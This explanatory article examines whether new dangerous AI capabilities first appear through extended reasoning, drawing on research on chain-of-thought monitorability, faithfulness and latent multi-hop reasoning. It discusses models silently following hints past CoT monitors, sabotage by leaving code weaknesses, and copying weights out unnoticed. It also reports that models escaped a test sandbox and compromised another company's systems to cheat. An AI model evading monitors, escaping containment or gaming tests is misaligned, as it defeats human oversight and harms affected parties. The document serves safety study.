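# Whether new dangerous AI capabilities appear first through extended reasoning in existing models

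## What does the claim say?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains the model once, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, and people then run it many times, for anything from a recipe to a week of programming. Researchers call running a trained model "inference." For about a decade, most gains in ability came from larger training runs. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, researchers have gained more by letting models compute for longer when people use them. The same model can therefore fail at a task when given little computation and succeed when given a lot.

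The claim is a forecast that a new dangerous AI ability will appear first in existing models, when they are run with long written reasoning, supporting software and a great deal of computation. Newer models would later show the same ability with little of this help. The forecast combines several claims, one of which is close to a truism.

### One errand, three ways

Suppose a traveler wants to see a castle, a market and a gallery in one day. The castle closes at noon, the market is open from 11 to 2, and the gallery opens at 1. Each visit takes an hour and a half, walking between any two places takes half an hour, and the last train home leaves at 5. In what order should the traveler go?

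A model can answer immediately. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes one forward pass, a run of the input through all of the model's layers. If the answer has to begin with the first stop, the model must pick "castle" over "market" or "gallery" in a single forward pass, without first working out the rest of the day in writing. A current model could probably plan three stops this way, but probably not fifteen.

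The model can also write out its steps before answering. The castle has to come before noon, so it goes first. Visiting the gallery next would take until 2:30, when the market has closed, so the market goes second and the gallery last. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT). Each sentence becomes input for the forward passes that follow, so later steps can build on earlier ones. As the programmer Armin Ronacher points out, reasoning traces "really are just text" that the model puts into a scratchpad before its final answer.

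Early users got models to produce chains of thought by asking for them. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to reason this way at length, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example, adapted from real outputs, in which models answer a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean".

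Now suppose the traveler gives only the names of the sights. The model needs today's opening hours and the train times, and it can't work these out by thinking longer. It can get them through a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up work, checks answers and starts new attempts. Here the scaffold might open a browser, prompt the model for twenty separate plans, test each against the timetable and discard any that would make the traveler miss the train.

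The three methods differ in their inference budget, the computation spent on one task, measured in tokens, attempts or money. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 5 million. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, raised the limit to 100 million for a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. On the non-cyber tests, their scaffold summarized earlier work when the record grew too long and let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run. "Extended reasoning" below means any run with a budget far above the usual, whether the budget goes to longer chains of thought, more attempts or a heavier scaffold.

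### Three claims run together

Let $p(m, x, b)$ be the chance that model $m$ succeeds at task $x$ with budget $b$. A capability is present when this chance reaches a threshold $\theta$ that the observer chooses. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as "unlocked" when a model solved it in at least two of five separate runs, to rule out lucky successes. Somebody worried about a single successful attack might want a much lower threshold, and a company hoping to automate a job might want a much higher one.

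The threshold level matters because a model can pass it through repeated attempts alone. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and there is a way to recognize a correct result, its chance of success in fourteen attempts is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. With a threshold of one half, the same model would count as having the capability if it gets fourteen attempts but not if it gets only one.

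With that in hand, the forecast separates into three claims:

- Some model can do the task with written reasoning before any model can do it without.
- A model that people already have can do the task on a large budget before a newer model can do it on an ordinary one.
- Somebody makes the expensive run, notices the success and reports it.

The written-reasoning claim concerns what an observer could read. If it holds, there is a monitoring window between the first model that can do the task with a chain of thought and the first that can do it without one. The existing-model claim concerns cost. Its warning period runs from the first time a model succeeds at high cost until the capability is cheap and routinely available. Neither period helps anyone unless the visibility claim also holds.

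One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A new model might do something dangerous at its ordinary settings on the day it comes out, but only by writing out pages of reasoning. That would support the written-reasoning claim and refute the existing-model claim. Or a developer might get an old model to do the task on a huge budget without telling anyone.

### The part that is true by definition

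Let $T(b)$ be the release date of the earliest model that reaches $\theta$ on budget $b$, and let $B$ be a larger budget. Assume that extra budget never hurts, so that $p$ does not fall as the budget rises. Then every model that passes at $b$ also passes at $B$. The models that pass at $B$ include all those that pass at $b$, and perhaps some older ones, so

$$T(B) \le T(b).$$

The first success at a large budget cannot come later than the first success at a small one. No experiment could show otherwise, so a capability appearing first at a large budget is not, by itself, evidence for anything. Similarly, allowing a model to write a chain of thought should not make it worse, because it can still write nothing.

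The assumption that extra budget never hurts does not always hold, though. Reasoning models sometimes produce repetitive or irrelevant chains of thought, and a long run can spoil a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues drew curves of success against tokens that cannot fall, because they credited a run with its best answer from the moment that answer appeared. When they instead scored only the first or last answer, in runs where the model got no feedback on whether it was right, success dropped on most of their benchmarks. It dropped most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. The assumption is safe where a person or a program can tell a good result from a bad one. An attacker breaking into a computer can usually tell whether the attempt worked, but a laboratory protocol for a pathogen may look correct on paper and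 fail when tried.

### What the definition leaves open

The inequality allows a lead of zero. The length of the lead depends on how much the extra budget improves performance, and McFadyen and colleagues found that this varies a lot. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points, averaged over six models, on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although the gain differed widely between models. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The lead also has an upper limit, since run-time computation can substitute for training over a span of only a few factors of ten in many cases, according to the research group Epoch AI.

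It is less obvious which model gets the first success. This example uses invented success rates for three models on one task, with a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Release | Ordinary budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 5% | 30% |
| B | July | 20% | 60% |
| C | following January | 55% | 90% |

The ability appears six months earlier at the large budget, as the inequality permits, but it appears in B, which has it on the day of release. If B's developer tests it at the large budget before launch, the ability is first seen in a new model reasoning at length, rather than in an existing one. If somebody builds a better scaffold for A in April and raises its 30% to 55%, the full forecast is correct, three months before B arrives.

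A model's success rate on a task does not change after training ends if the budget and the scaffold stay fixed. An existing model can show something new only if somebody raises the budget, improves the scaffold or tries a task that nobody had tried. The existing-model claim therefore depends on these things happening quickly compared with the arrival of new models, and it could easily be true in one field and false in another.

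Measurements by McFadyen and colleagues give some reason to doubt the claim. At large computation budgets, later generations of models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks where they compared generations, and the tasks that newer models were the first to unlock tended to be harder. So for many of the hardest tasks, a recent model with a lot of computation was the first to succeed, and older models failed with the same amount. However, they used one deliberately simple scaffold for every model, and a determined team might have gotten more out of the older models with a scaffold built for the task.

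In the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways ability can grow without a new model: inference gain (more computation per task), systems gain (scaffolds, tools and narrow further training) and asset gain (access to restricted things such as classified data). They also address an objection close to the one above, that many of the best-known results with scaffolds came from models at or near the frontier, which leaves the model as the main constraint. They reply that as widely accessible ability improves, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the newest models remain the most capable. That seems right about risk, but it largely concedes that new dangerous capabilities appear first in new models.

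*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from early 2025, put the price of running OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting at about $3,000 for a single visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI test. Few people will spend that much just to find out whether a model can do a task. According to the post, inference costs were also falling about tenfold a year, so the same run might cost $300 a year later. A warning period could therefore end because prices fell, without a newer model.

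Developers have the most reason to pay for expensive runs, and they may not publish the results. In a reply to that post, the essayist Gwern argued that a developer's best use of such a run is to generate training data for the next model, so outsiders may never see the models in between. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a GovAI report by the philosopher Toby Ord, likewise warns that policymakers may know less about what the best models can do if companies use inference computation inside training.

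### Which abilities count as dangerous, and why the order matters

A test for dangerous capabilities asks what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) puts it. That is a separate question from whether the model behaves as its developers intended. Four abilities matter most here:

- carrying out a serious cyberattack, from finding an unknown flaw to moving through a network
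- giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon
- doing AI research with little human input, which could bring the other dangers forward
- keeping up a deception over a long piece of work, for instance to sabotage a project or to copy the model's own weights to an outside computer unnoticed

Some of this has already happened. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had broken out of their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's preliminary account is that the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The evidence on biology is more indirect. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

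If dangerous capabilities appear first through extended reasoning, forecasters can use what a model does with a lot of compute today to predict what will take little compute later. Overseers would also have a chance to catch an attempt at a dangerous task, because a person or a second model could read the long chain of thought the task requires at first. But a safety test done once before release could miss an ability that better scaffolds and bigger compute budgets bring out in the same model months later, when outsiders may already have downloaded its weights.

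### The nearest published statements

No single author seems to have put forward the whole forecast, but several have published parts of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from several AI companies and safety organizations, give the fullest statement of the written-reasoning claim in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argue that today's models must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, because a single forward pass allows only so many steps in sequence, and that people can by default understand what the chain of thought contains. They think that many of the most severe harms would involve tasks this difficult, especially harms that take planning and the avoidance of detection, though they call this an open question and note that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning. Models can already do more than trivial tasks without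 writing anything down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) estimate that they can handle questions that take a person about three minutes.

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) contains an early version of the existing-model claim. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that if agents built from language models work better, the world will reach any given level of AI capability with weaker individual models. He considered this good for safety, since people can follow what such agents do more easily than what happens inside a larger model. He also warned that if few people invest in agents, a small later investment could quickly make existing models much more capable, a risk he called an "overhang".

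A less reassured commenter under Christiano's post wrote that models need visible reasoning only for the hardest tasks they can do, and easily internalize the rest. Another participant disputed that models can reliably chain even a few steps together internally. If the first commenter is right, every new ability could still appear first in written reasoning, but models would later perform the same tasks without writing their reasoning out.

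## Does written reasoning matter less as models improve?

Experiments appear to support both answers. On the same questions, a stronger model often gains less from a chain of thought than a weaker one does. But a given model gains more on harder questions, until they get so hard that it fails with or without a chain of thought. Taken alone, the first result could suggest that written reasoning will soon stop mattering, which would close the monitoring window, while the second could suggest that models will keep needing it for anything they have only just become able to do.

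Both results concern the CoT benefit, a model's success rate with a chain of thought minus its success rate without one. For model $m$ and task $x$,

$$\Delta(m,x) = p_{\text{with}}(m,x) - p_{\text{without}}(m,x).$$

The benefit of written reasoning can shrink as stronger models attempt the same task $x$ (a task-fixed comparison) and still grow as the same model $m$ attempts harder tasks (a model-fixed comparison). It is easy to cite one result as if it settled the other.

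### Stronger models on the same tasks

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known task-fixed experiment. The researchers gave eight multiple-choice tests to a series of language models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The tests included grade-school science, algebra word problems and logic questions from China's civil-service examination. Each model answered every question twice, once immediately and once after a chain of thought, and the researchers counted how often the two answers matched. They took a match as a sign that the model had not relied on its written reasoning.

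On most of the tests, the match rate fell and then rose as model size increased. Small models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight tests, and more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, probably because they could not reason well enough in writing for it to help. The rise above 13 billion is more worrying for anybody who hopes to read a model's reasoning, since it suggests that larger models rely less on what they write.

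The largest model also relied on its reasoning much more on some tests than on others. The chain of thought changed its final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the science tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra. Accuracy on algebra rose from 28% to 43% with a chain of thought, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% either way. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, which give the model extra tokens to compute over but no written steps, accuracy did not rise on any test.

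A high match rate can simply mean that the model is good at the test, as those 96% figures illustrate. Each question has one right answer, so if a model gets 96% of the questions right both with and without a chain of thought, its two answers must agree on at least 92% of them ($0.96 + 0.96 - 1$), whether or not it used what it wrote.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that this was a large part of the story. They repeated the experiment on three families of openly available models, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia. They also corrected for a quirk of weak models, which may pick the letter "A" whatever the question and so match themselves for no interesting reason. To do this, they shuffled the answer choices and divided the match rate by the rate at which a model picks the same letter anyway:

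$$\text{normalized match rate} = \frac{\Pr[\text{answer without CoT} = \text{answer with CoT}]}{\Pr[\text{letter without CoT} = \text{letter without CoT after shuffling}]}$$

After the correction, the V became much shallower among the small Pythia models, and the match rate still rose with model size among the larger Llama 2 models. But across all the models and tests, the normalized rate closely followed accuracy, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for) of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before. Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using the match rate to judge whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer.

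The blogger nostalgebraist came to a similar view in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. In the post's thought experiment, a machine takes over your voice and makes you say "Everyone in France speaks Italian, so the most common language in Paris is", then gives you back control to supply the last word. Most people would ignore the forced reasoning and say "French". Larger models are in this position more often because more questions are easy for them. On an easy question, the chain of thought and the answer may both come from something the model had already worked out in a single forward pass. Lanham and colleagues had also suggested this explanation. If it is right, the rise above 13 billion parameters reflects how easy the tests had become more than how large models handle difficult work.

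Two years later, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models. Each model answered 198 PhD-level science questions 25 times under each prompt. Telling the models to think step by step, rather than to give only the answer, improved average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 4.4% gain for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%.

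In these results, asking for reasoning produced gains of more than 10% for some ordinary models but almost none for reasoning models. Reasoning models already produce a chain of thought before they answer, so their small gains show only that asking for reasoning adds little, not how they would perform without reasoning.

The figures for the other models have a milder version of the same problem, because a model asked for only the answer may reason in writing anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons, including Wharton's. They then measured its effect on 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters. They compared asking for a direct answer with forcing one, which they did by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping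 the model after at most 16 more tokens. When only asked, the models ran past 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in two mathematics tests, and well over half of those long answers contained reasoning. Models did this more on harder questions, where written reasoning probably helps most.

The relation between ability and CoT benefit depended on the baseline. The table shows the change in CoT benefit, in percentage points, for each extra point of accuracy in direct answers.

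| Test | Direct answer requested | Direct answer forced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | −0.32 | +0.34 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | +0.33 | +0.82 |

The stronger models in this group gained more from a chain of thought on all three tests, measured against answers the models were forced to give without one. They had appeared to gain less on GSM8K when the models were only asked to skip the chain of thought.

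That doesn't mean the benefit keeps rising. Eight of the open models, nearly all from Alibaba's Qwen family, averaged 43% on GSM8K with forced answers and 96% with a chain of thought, a gain of 52 points. Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship and the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics tests, gained only 6 points over its forced answers. On MATH-500, the eight open models gained 51 points and Qwen4-Max gained 16. (Over its requested answers, Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 points there, so the usual method would have missed most of the benefit.)

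On a fixed test, the benefit of written reasoning seems to rise with ability and later fall. Very weak models can't use written reasoning, and very strong ones can answer most of the questions without it. Whether a given generation of models is in the rising or falling part depends on the test. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes, found that the benefit was still rising with ability among recent models. Turning on extended reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worse and made no clear difference to a 35-billion-parameter one. It added 7 to 12 points for three frontier-scale models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5.

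Switching a model's reasoning off doesn't guarantee a clean baseline either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that with thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Models did this less on multiple-choice questions and least on yes-or-no questions. For five models whose thinking mode was fully off, a strict instruction to give only the answer lowered accuracy on open-ended tasks by about 15 points on average. A model that still reasons with reasoning supposedly off will seem to need it less than it does, so published figures probably overstate how well models do without it. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be turned off at all, according to Ariel and colleagues, which makes the problem worse for the models that matter most.

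### Harder tasks for the same model

Lanham and colleagues saw both trends in a single experiment, in which models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. On any given kind of sum, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without a chain of thought. But a model of any given size was less likely to do so on harder sums. If difficulty explains the pattern, the model that relies most on its reasoning should be larger for harder sums. When Bentham and colleagues tested Llama 2, however, it was the 13-billion-parameter model for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. They had only three model sizes, though, so they could easily have missed a shift.

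Newer work on mathematics and puzzles shows the same pattern. In *AdaptThink* (2025), a reasoning model that skipped its thinking did about as well as usual on the three easiest of five levels of mathematics problems, and slightly better on the easiest. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared pairs of models, with and without long reasoning, on puzzles of adjustable complexity. Reasoning brought no advantage on simple puzzles and a growing one on puzzles of medium complexity, while both models scored zero on the most complex. Today's models would presumably solve more complex puzzles before failing, but the pattern should be the same. The benefit of CoT is the difference between the success rates with and without it. Both rates are close to 100% when a task is trivial and close to zero when it is hopeless, so the benefit can only be large in between.

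*When More Is Less* reports that the chain-of-thought length that gives the best accuracy is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found the same within the Llama 3 and Qwen families. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) measured how far through its reasoning a model was when its answer was settled. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this was after 18% of the text on the easiest mathematics problems and 33% on the hardest. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 13% and 32%. Problem difficulty mattered much more here than model size. Even on the hardest problems, the last two thirds of the text did not change the answer, so a long chain of thought does not prove that the model needed all of it.

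None of these experiments involves a model doing something that an overseer would want to catch. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) comes closer. It repeats an experiment that *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) ran only on Google's Gemini models. The models answer graduate-level science questions with no hint, with a wrong answer they can copy from the data around the question, or with a rule that leads to a wrong answer only after a calculation. For instance, with letters numbered from A = 0, the rule might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when the sum is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

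Emmons and colleagues found that the Gemini models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The models picked the answer from the computed hint barely more often than they would have with no hint, and when they did follow it, they often wrote out the calculation. This fits the working-memory argument of Korbak and colleagues, since copying the answer from the simple hint takes no calculation.

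Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models from 6 families on questions that each model could usually answer correctly by itself. All 11 followed simple hints more often than chance, but the rate of silent following varied widely. It was 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5. With computed hints, the rate fell close to the baseline for most models. It was 5 points above the baseline for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, and 17 points above it for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of computed hint from the others.

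They also measured how much the models needed a chain of thought to decode the hints. This "CoT-necessity," which Dhoot had called "decode-necessity" in an earlier blog post, is a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. It is the CoT benefit with the hint as the task. They used five kinds of hint, including multiplication of large numbers, small logic puzzles and repeated calculations, each at three levels of difficulty.

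Whether a model needed written reasoning depended on both the model and the task. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without a chain of thought, but OLMo3-32B's accuracy without one fell from 83% on the easiest level to 28% on the middle level and 4% on the hardest. Most models needed a chain of thought for multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points from it, while GPT-5.5 gained about 50. A safety argument that relies on one model needing to reason in writing therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next model.

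Difficulty level mattered less than the kind of hint. For most models, accuracy without a chain of thought stayed about the same across the three levels. This may be partly because the multiplication hints require finding the remainder when a product is divided by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. A model that uses this shortcut does no more work for five-digit numbers than for three-digit ones. A problem that is harder for a person, or looks harder, may not take a model more steps.

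The experiment has other limitations. It can't show whether a model ignores a computed hint because it can't decode it or because it may be less inclined to follow hints once it has started to reason explicitly. The tasks were also well within the models' abilities, since nearly every model decoded nearly every hint with a chain of thought. Models often wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently. Silent following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, including those where the chain of thought was unnecessary. But nobody had told the models to hide anything, and training can change this habit. In the public training checkpoints of OLMo-3, the model did not acknowledge 43% of its hint-following after the first stage of post-training and 57% after the next.

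### An invented example with two models

A simple model shows how the two comparisons fit together. All the numbers here are invented. A model's time horizon $h$ is the time that people need for tasks which the model completes half the time. Suppose its success rate on a task that takes people time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{h}{h+t}.$$

This gives one half when $t = h$, nearly 1 for much shorter tasks and nearly 0 for much longer ones. Model A has a horizon of 60 minutes with a chain of thought and 2 minutes without. Model B is stronger, with a horizon of 240 minutes with a chain of thought and 4 minutes without.

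| Task length | A with CoT | A without | A's benefit | B with CoT | B without | B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 99% | 57% | 0.42 |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 3% | 0.47 | 80% | 6% | 0.74 |
| 240 minutes | 20% | 1% | 0.19 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 |

In this example, the CoT benefit falls from model A to model B on tasks shorter than about 11 minutes and rises on longer ones. It falls from 0.55 to 0.42 on 3-minute tasks and rises from 0.47 to 0.74 on 60-minute tasks. Researchers who test only 3-minute tasks may therefore report that written reasoning matters less as models improve.

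For each model in the table, the benefit of a chain of thought is small on trivial tasks, grows as tasks get longer, and shrinks again once the model starts to fail even with a chain of thought. If $H$ is the horizon with a chain of thought and $h$ the horizon without, the benefit is largest for tasks of length $\sqrt{Hh}$, which is about 11 minutes for A and 31 minutes for B. As models improve, the greatest benefit from written reasoning shifts from short tasks to longer ones.

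Neither trend quite answers the question about new dangerous capabilities, because a capability first appears at the limit of what the best model can do. If it were much easier, an earlier model would probably have had it already. So the relevant comparison is between each model's performance on the hardest tasks it can do. If that means tasks it completes 50% of the time with a chain of thought, these are the 60-minute tasks for A and the 240-minute tasks for B. Without a chain of thought, A succeeds on its hardest tasks about 3% of the time and B about 2% of the time. B therefore depends slightly more on written reasoning for new capabilities, even though it is better than A at everything, with or without written reasoning.

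The general formula for success without a chain of thought at a model's own limit is

$$\frac{h}{h+H} = \frac{1}{1+H/h},$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two horizons. The ratio is 30 for A and 60 for B. If B's horizon without a chain of thought had grown to 40 minutes instead of 4, the ratio would be 6, and B would succeed silently at its limit about 14% of the time. Written reasoning would then matter less for new capabilities than it did for A. The fate of the written-reasoning claim therefore depends on whether models get better at silent work faster than they get better at work with a chain of thought. A falling CoT benefit on an old test can't settle that, because the benefit on short tasks would fall in either case.

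A lower threshold makes the dependence stronger. An observer who worries about a 10% chance of success would look at tasks nine times as long as the model's horizon. For A, these are 9-hour tasks, and without a chain of thought it would succeed on them less than 0.4% of the time.

### Where this comparison misleads

The formula assumes that tasks that take people longer also take a model more steps. That is reasonable for long calculations, and probably for planning an attack on a network, but it is wrong for tasks that mainly need knowledge. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains from a chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. *BrainBench* (2026)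 reports that extended thinking added only about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on commonsense questions, and lowered their scores in several categories.

Suppose somebody needs one obscure fact to get a dangerous project working. A person might spend days in a library looking for it, but a model that learned the fact in training can probably give it immediately. For tasks like this, the two horizons would be nearly equal, and a model at the limit of its ability would succeed almost as often without a chain of thought as with one. A new model could then bring a new capability with no written reasoning for anybody to read. Help with biological weapons presumably involves both tasks that depend on a fact and tasks that require a long series of decisions, so one average for the whole field could hide the difference.

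A 2% success rate also doesn't mean that B can't do the task silently, because about 35 independent attempts would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. But an attempt on a live system may well alert its defenders, and attempts at a very hard task may not be independent, because a model that can't do a necessary step will fail every time.

The comparison is least useful for harmful acts that are well within a model's ability. For example, a model that reviews code could choose not to report a flaw it has noticed, or one that writes code could leave a small weakness in it. Such acts might be no harder than a 3-minute task, which model B in the example already completes without a chain of thought 57% of the time. They may become dangerous only when a company gives the model access to something important, long after models first acquired the skill. For these acts, the task-fixed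 comparison is more useful, and a falling CoT benefit is bad news because it may mean that models can now do without visible reasoning what they once had to write out.

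## How long before a model can do the same work without writing its reasoning down?

In the invented example, model B answered three-minute questions without writing its reasoning down a little more than half the time. Real models reached roughly that level in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well past it in September. How much a model can do this way depends partly on how a forward pass works.

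### Why long chains of steps pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Large models whose designs are public have between 50 and 100. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to choose the next token.

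To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" without writing out its reasoning, a model has to arrive at 86 in one layer and turn 86 into radon in a later one. If the only layer that links 86 to radon comes before the one that produces 86, the model fails, even though it knows both facts. A question with fifteen such steps needs fifteen groups of layers in the right order, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete.

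A model that is allowed to write its reasoning down can write "86". That token enters at the first layer, so the model can use every layer again. After writing a thousand tokens, the model has gone through all its layers a thousand times in sequence. Korbak and colleagues base their working-memory argument on the fact that, in an ordinary transformer, writing a token is the only way to get a result from a late layer back to an early one.

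An obvious objection is that the model seems to have a private memory alongside its text. As the model generates text, the software saves the internal results for every earlier token in the key-value cache, and the model uses them to compute later tokens. Those results contain thousands of numbers per token, which hold far more information than the written word.

The model does have a cache of its earlier hidden work, but the cache doesn't let it take more steps in sequence. When processing a new token at layer 30, the model can use what it had computed for earlier tokens by layer 29, but it can't feed an earlier token's layer 60 result back in at layer 1. Because hidden information can move only up through the layers or across to later tokens, a hidden chain of steps can pass through the layers at most once, however much text it spans.

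Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this reply into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. To avoid arguments about what counts as a layer, the three Google DeepMind researchers break everything down into simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers then has depth three, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Adding $n$ numbers has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$. For a transformer with $L$ layers, lists of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, the depth grows no faster than

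$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

For the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, which has a billion parameters, they calculated an upper bound on depth of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ operations, where $T$ is the length of the text. At the model's maximum text length this comes to 4,490. Only 120 of those operations come from the length of the text, so the cache adds little. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662, about 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

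These numbers are upper limits, and a model may use much less depth than its design allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a result from complexity theory. If widely believed conjectures are true, some problems that a computer can solve step by step in reasonable time, including planning in an uncertain environment, can't be solved by shallow computations of any practical width. This is a reason to expect that models will need to write something down to plan a long attack, but it isn't proof, because the theorem is about solving every instance of the problem and an attacker needs only one plan that works. The argument also implies only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and people may not be able to read it.

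### Chains of facts

Questions like the one about Tesla make a convenient test because researchers can count the steps, or "hops". But a model may answer correctly because it has seen a text that links Tesla directly to radon, or because it guessed. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided these problems by using further training to teach invented facts to models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. When both facts were invented, the models couldn't combine them without a chain of thought. When one was invented and the models had learned the other in their original training, they could. Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that models can take two hops silently. They also caution that an artificial set-up can hide an ability the model has, just as a careless one can suggest an ability it lacks.

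Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that link real facts in unlikely combinations, such as the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
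|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off. Greenblatt instead forced an immediate answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

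Claude and Gemini were helped in this test by filler tokens. The numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question before the model had to answer. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots did not improve their models' performance, so models acquired the ability to use filler later. Filler also helps in mathematics. It raised Opus 4.5's score without a chain of thought from 45% to 51% on about 900 fairly easy competition problems, and so did repeating the problem several times.

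Filler, such as counting to 300, doesn't remove the limit on serial steps, because it carries no result back to the first layer. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. That may still help with a chain of facts, perhaps because the model gets several chances to find each fact in an early enough layer.

Greenblatt's other tests suggest that the number of layers does not yet limit models at four hops. When he put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. So the model had enough layers for four steps when it could read the facts, but it had trouble recalling them in the right order. Better training could presumably reduce that trouble without adding layers.

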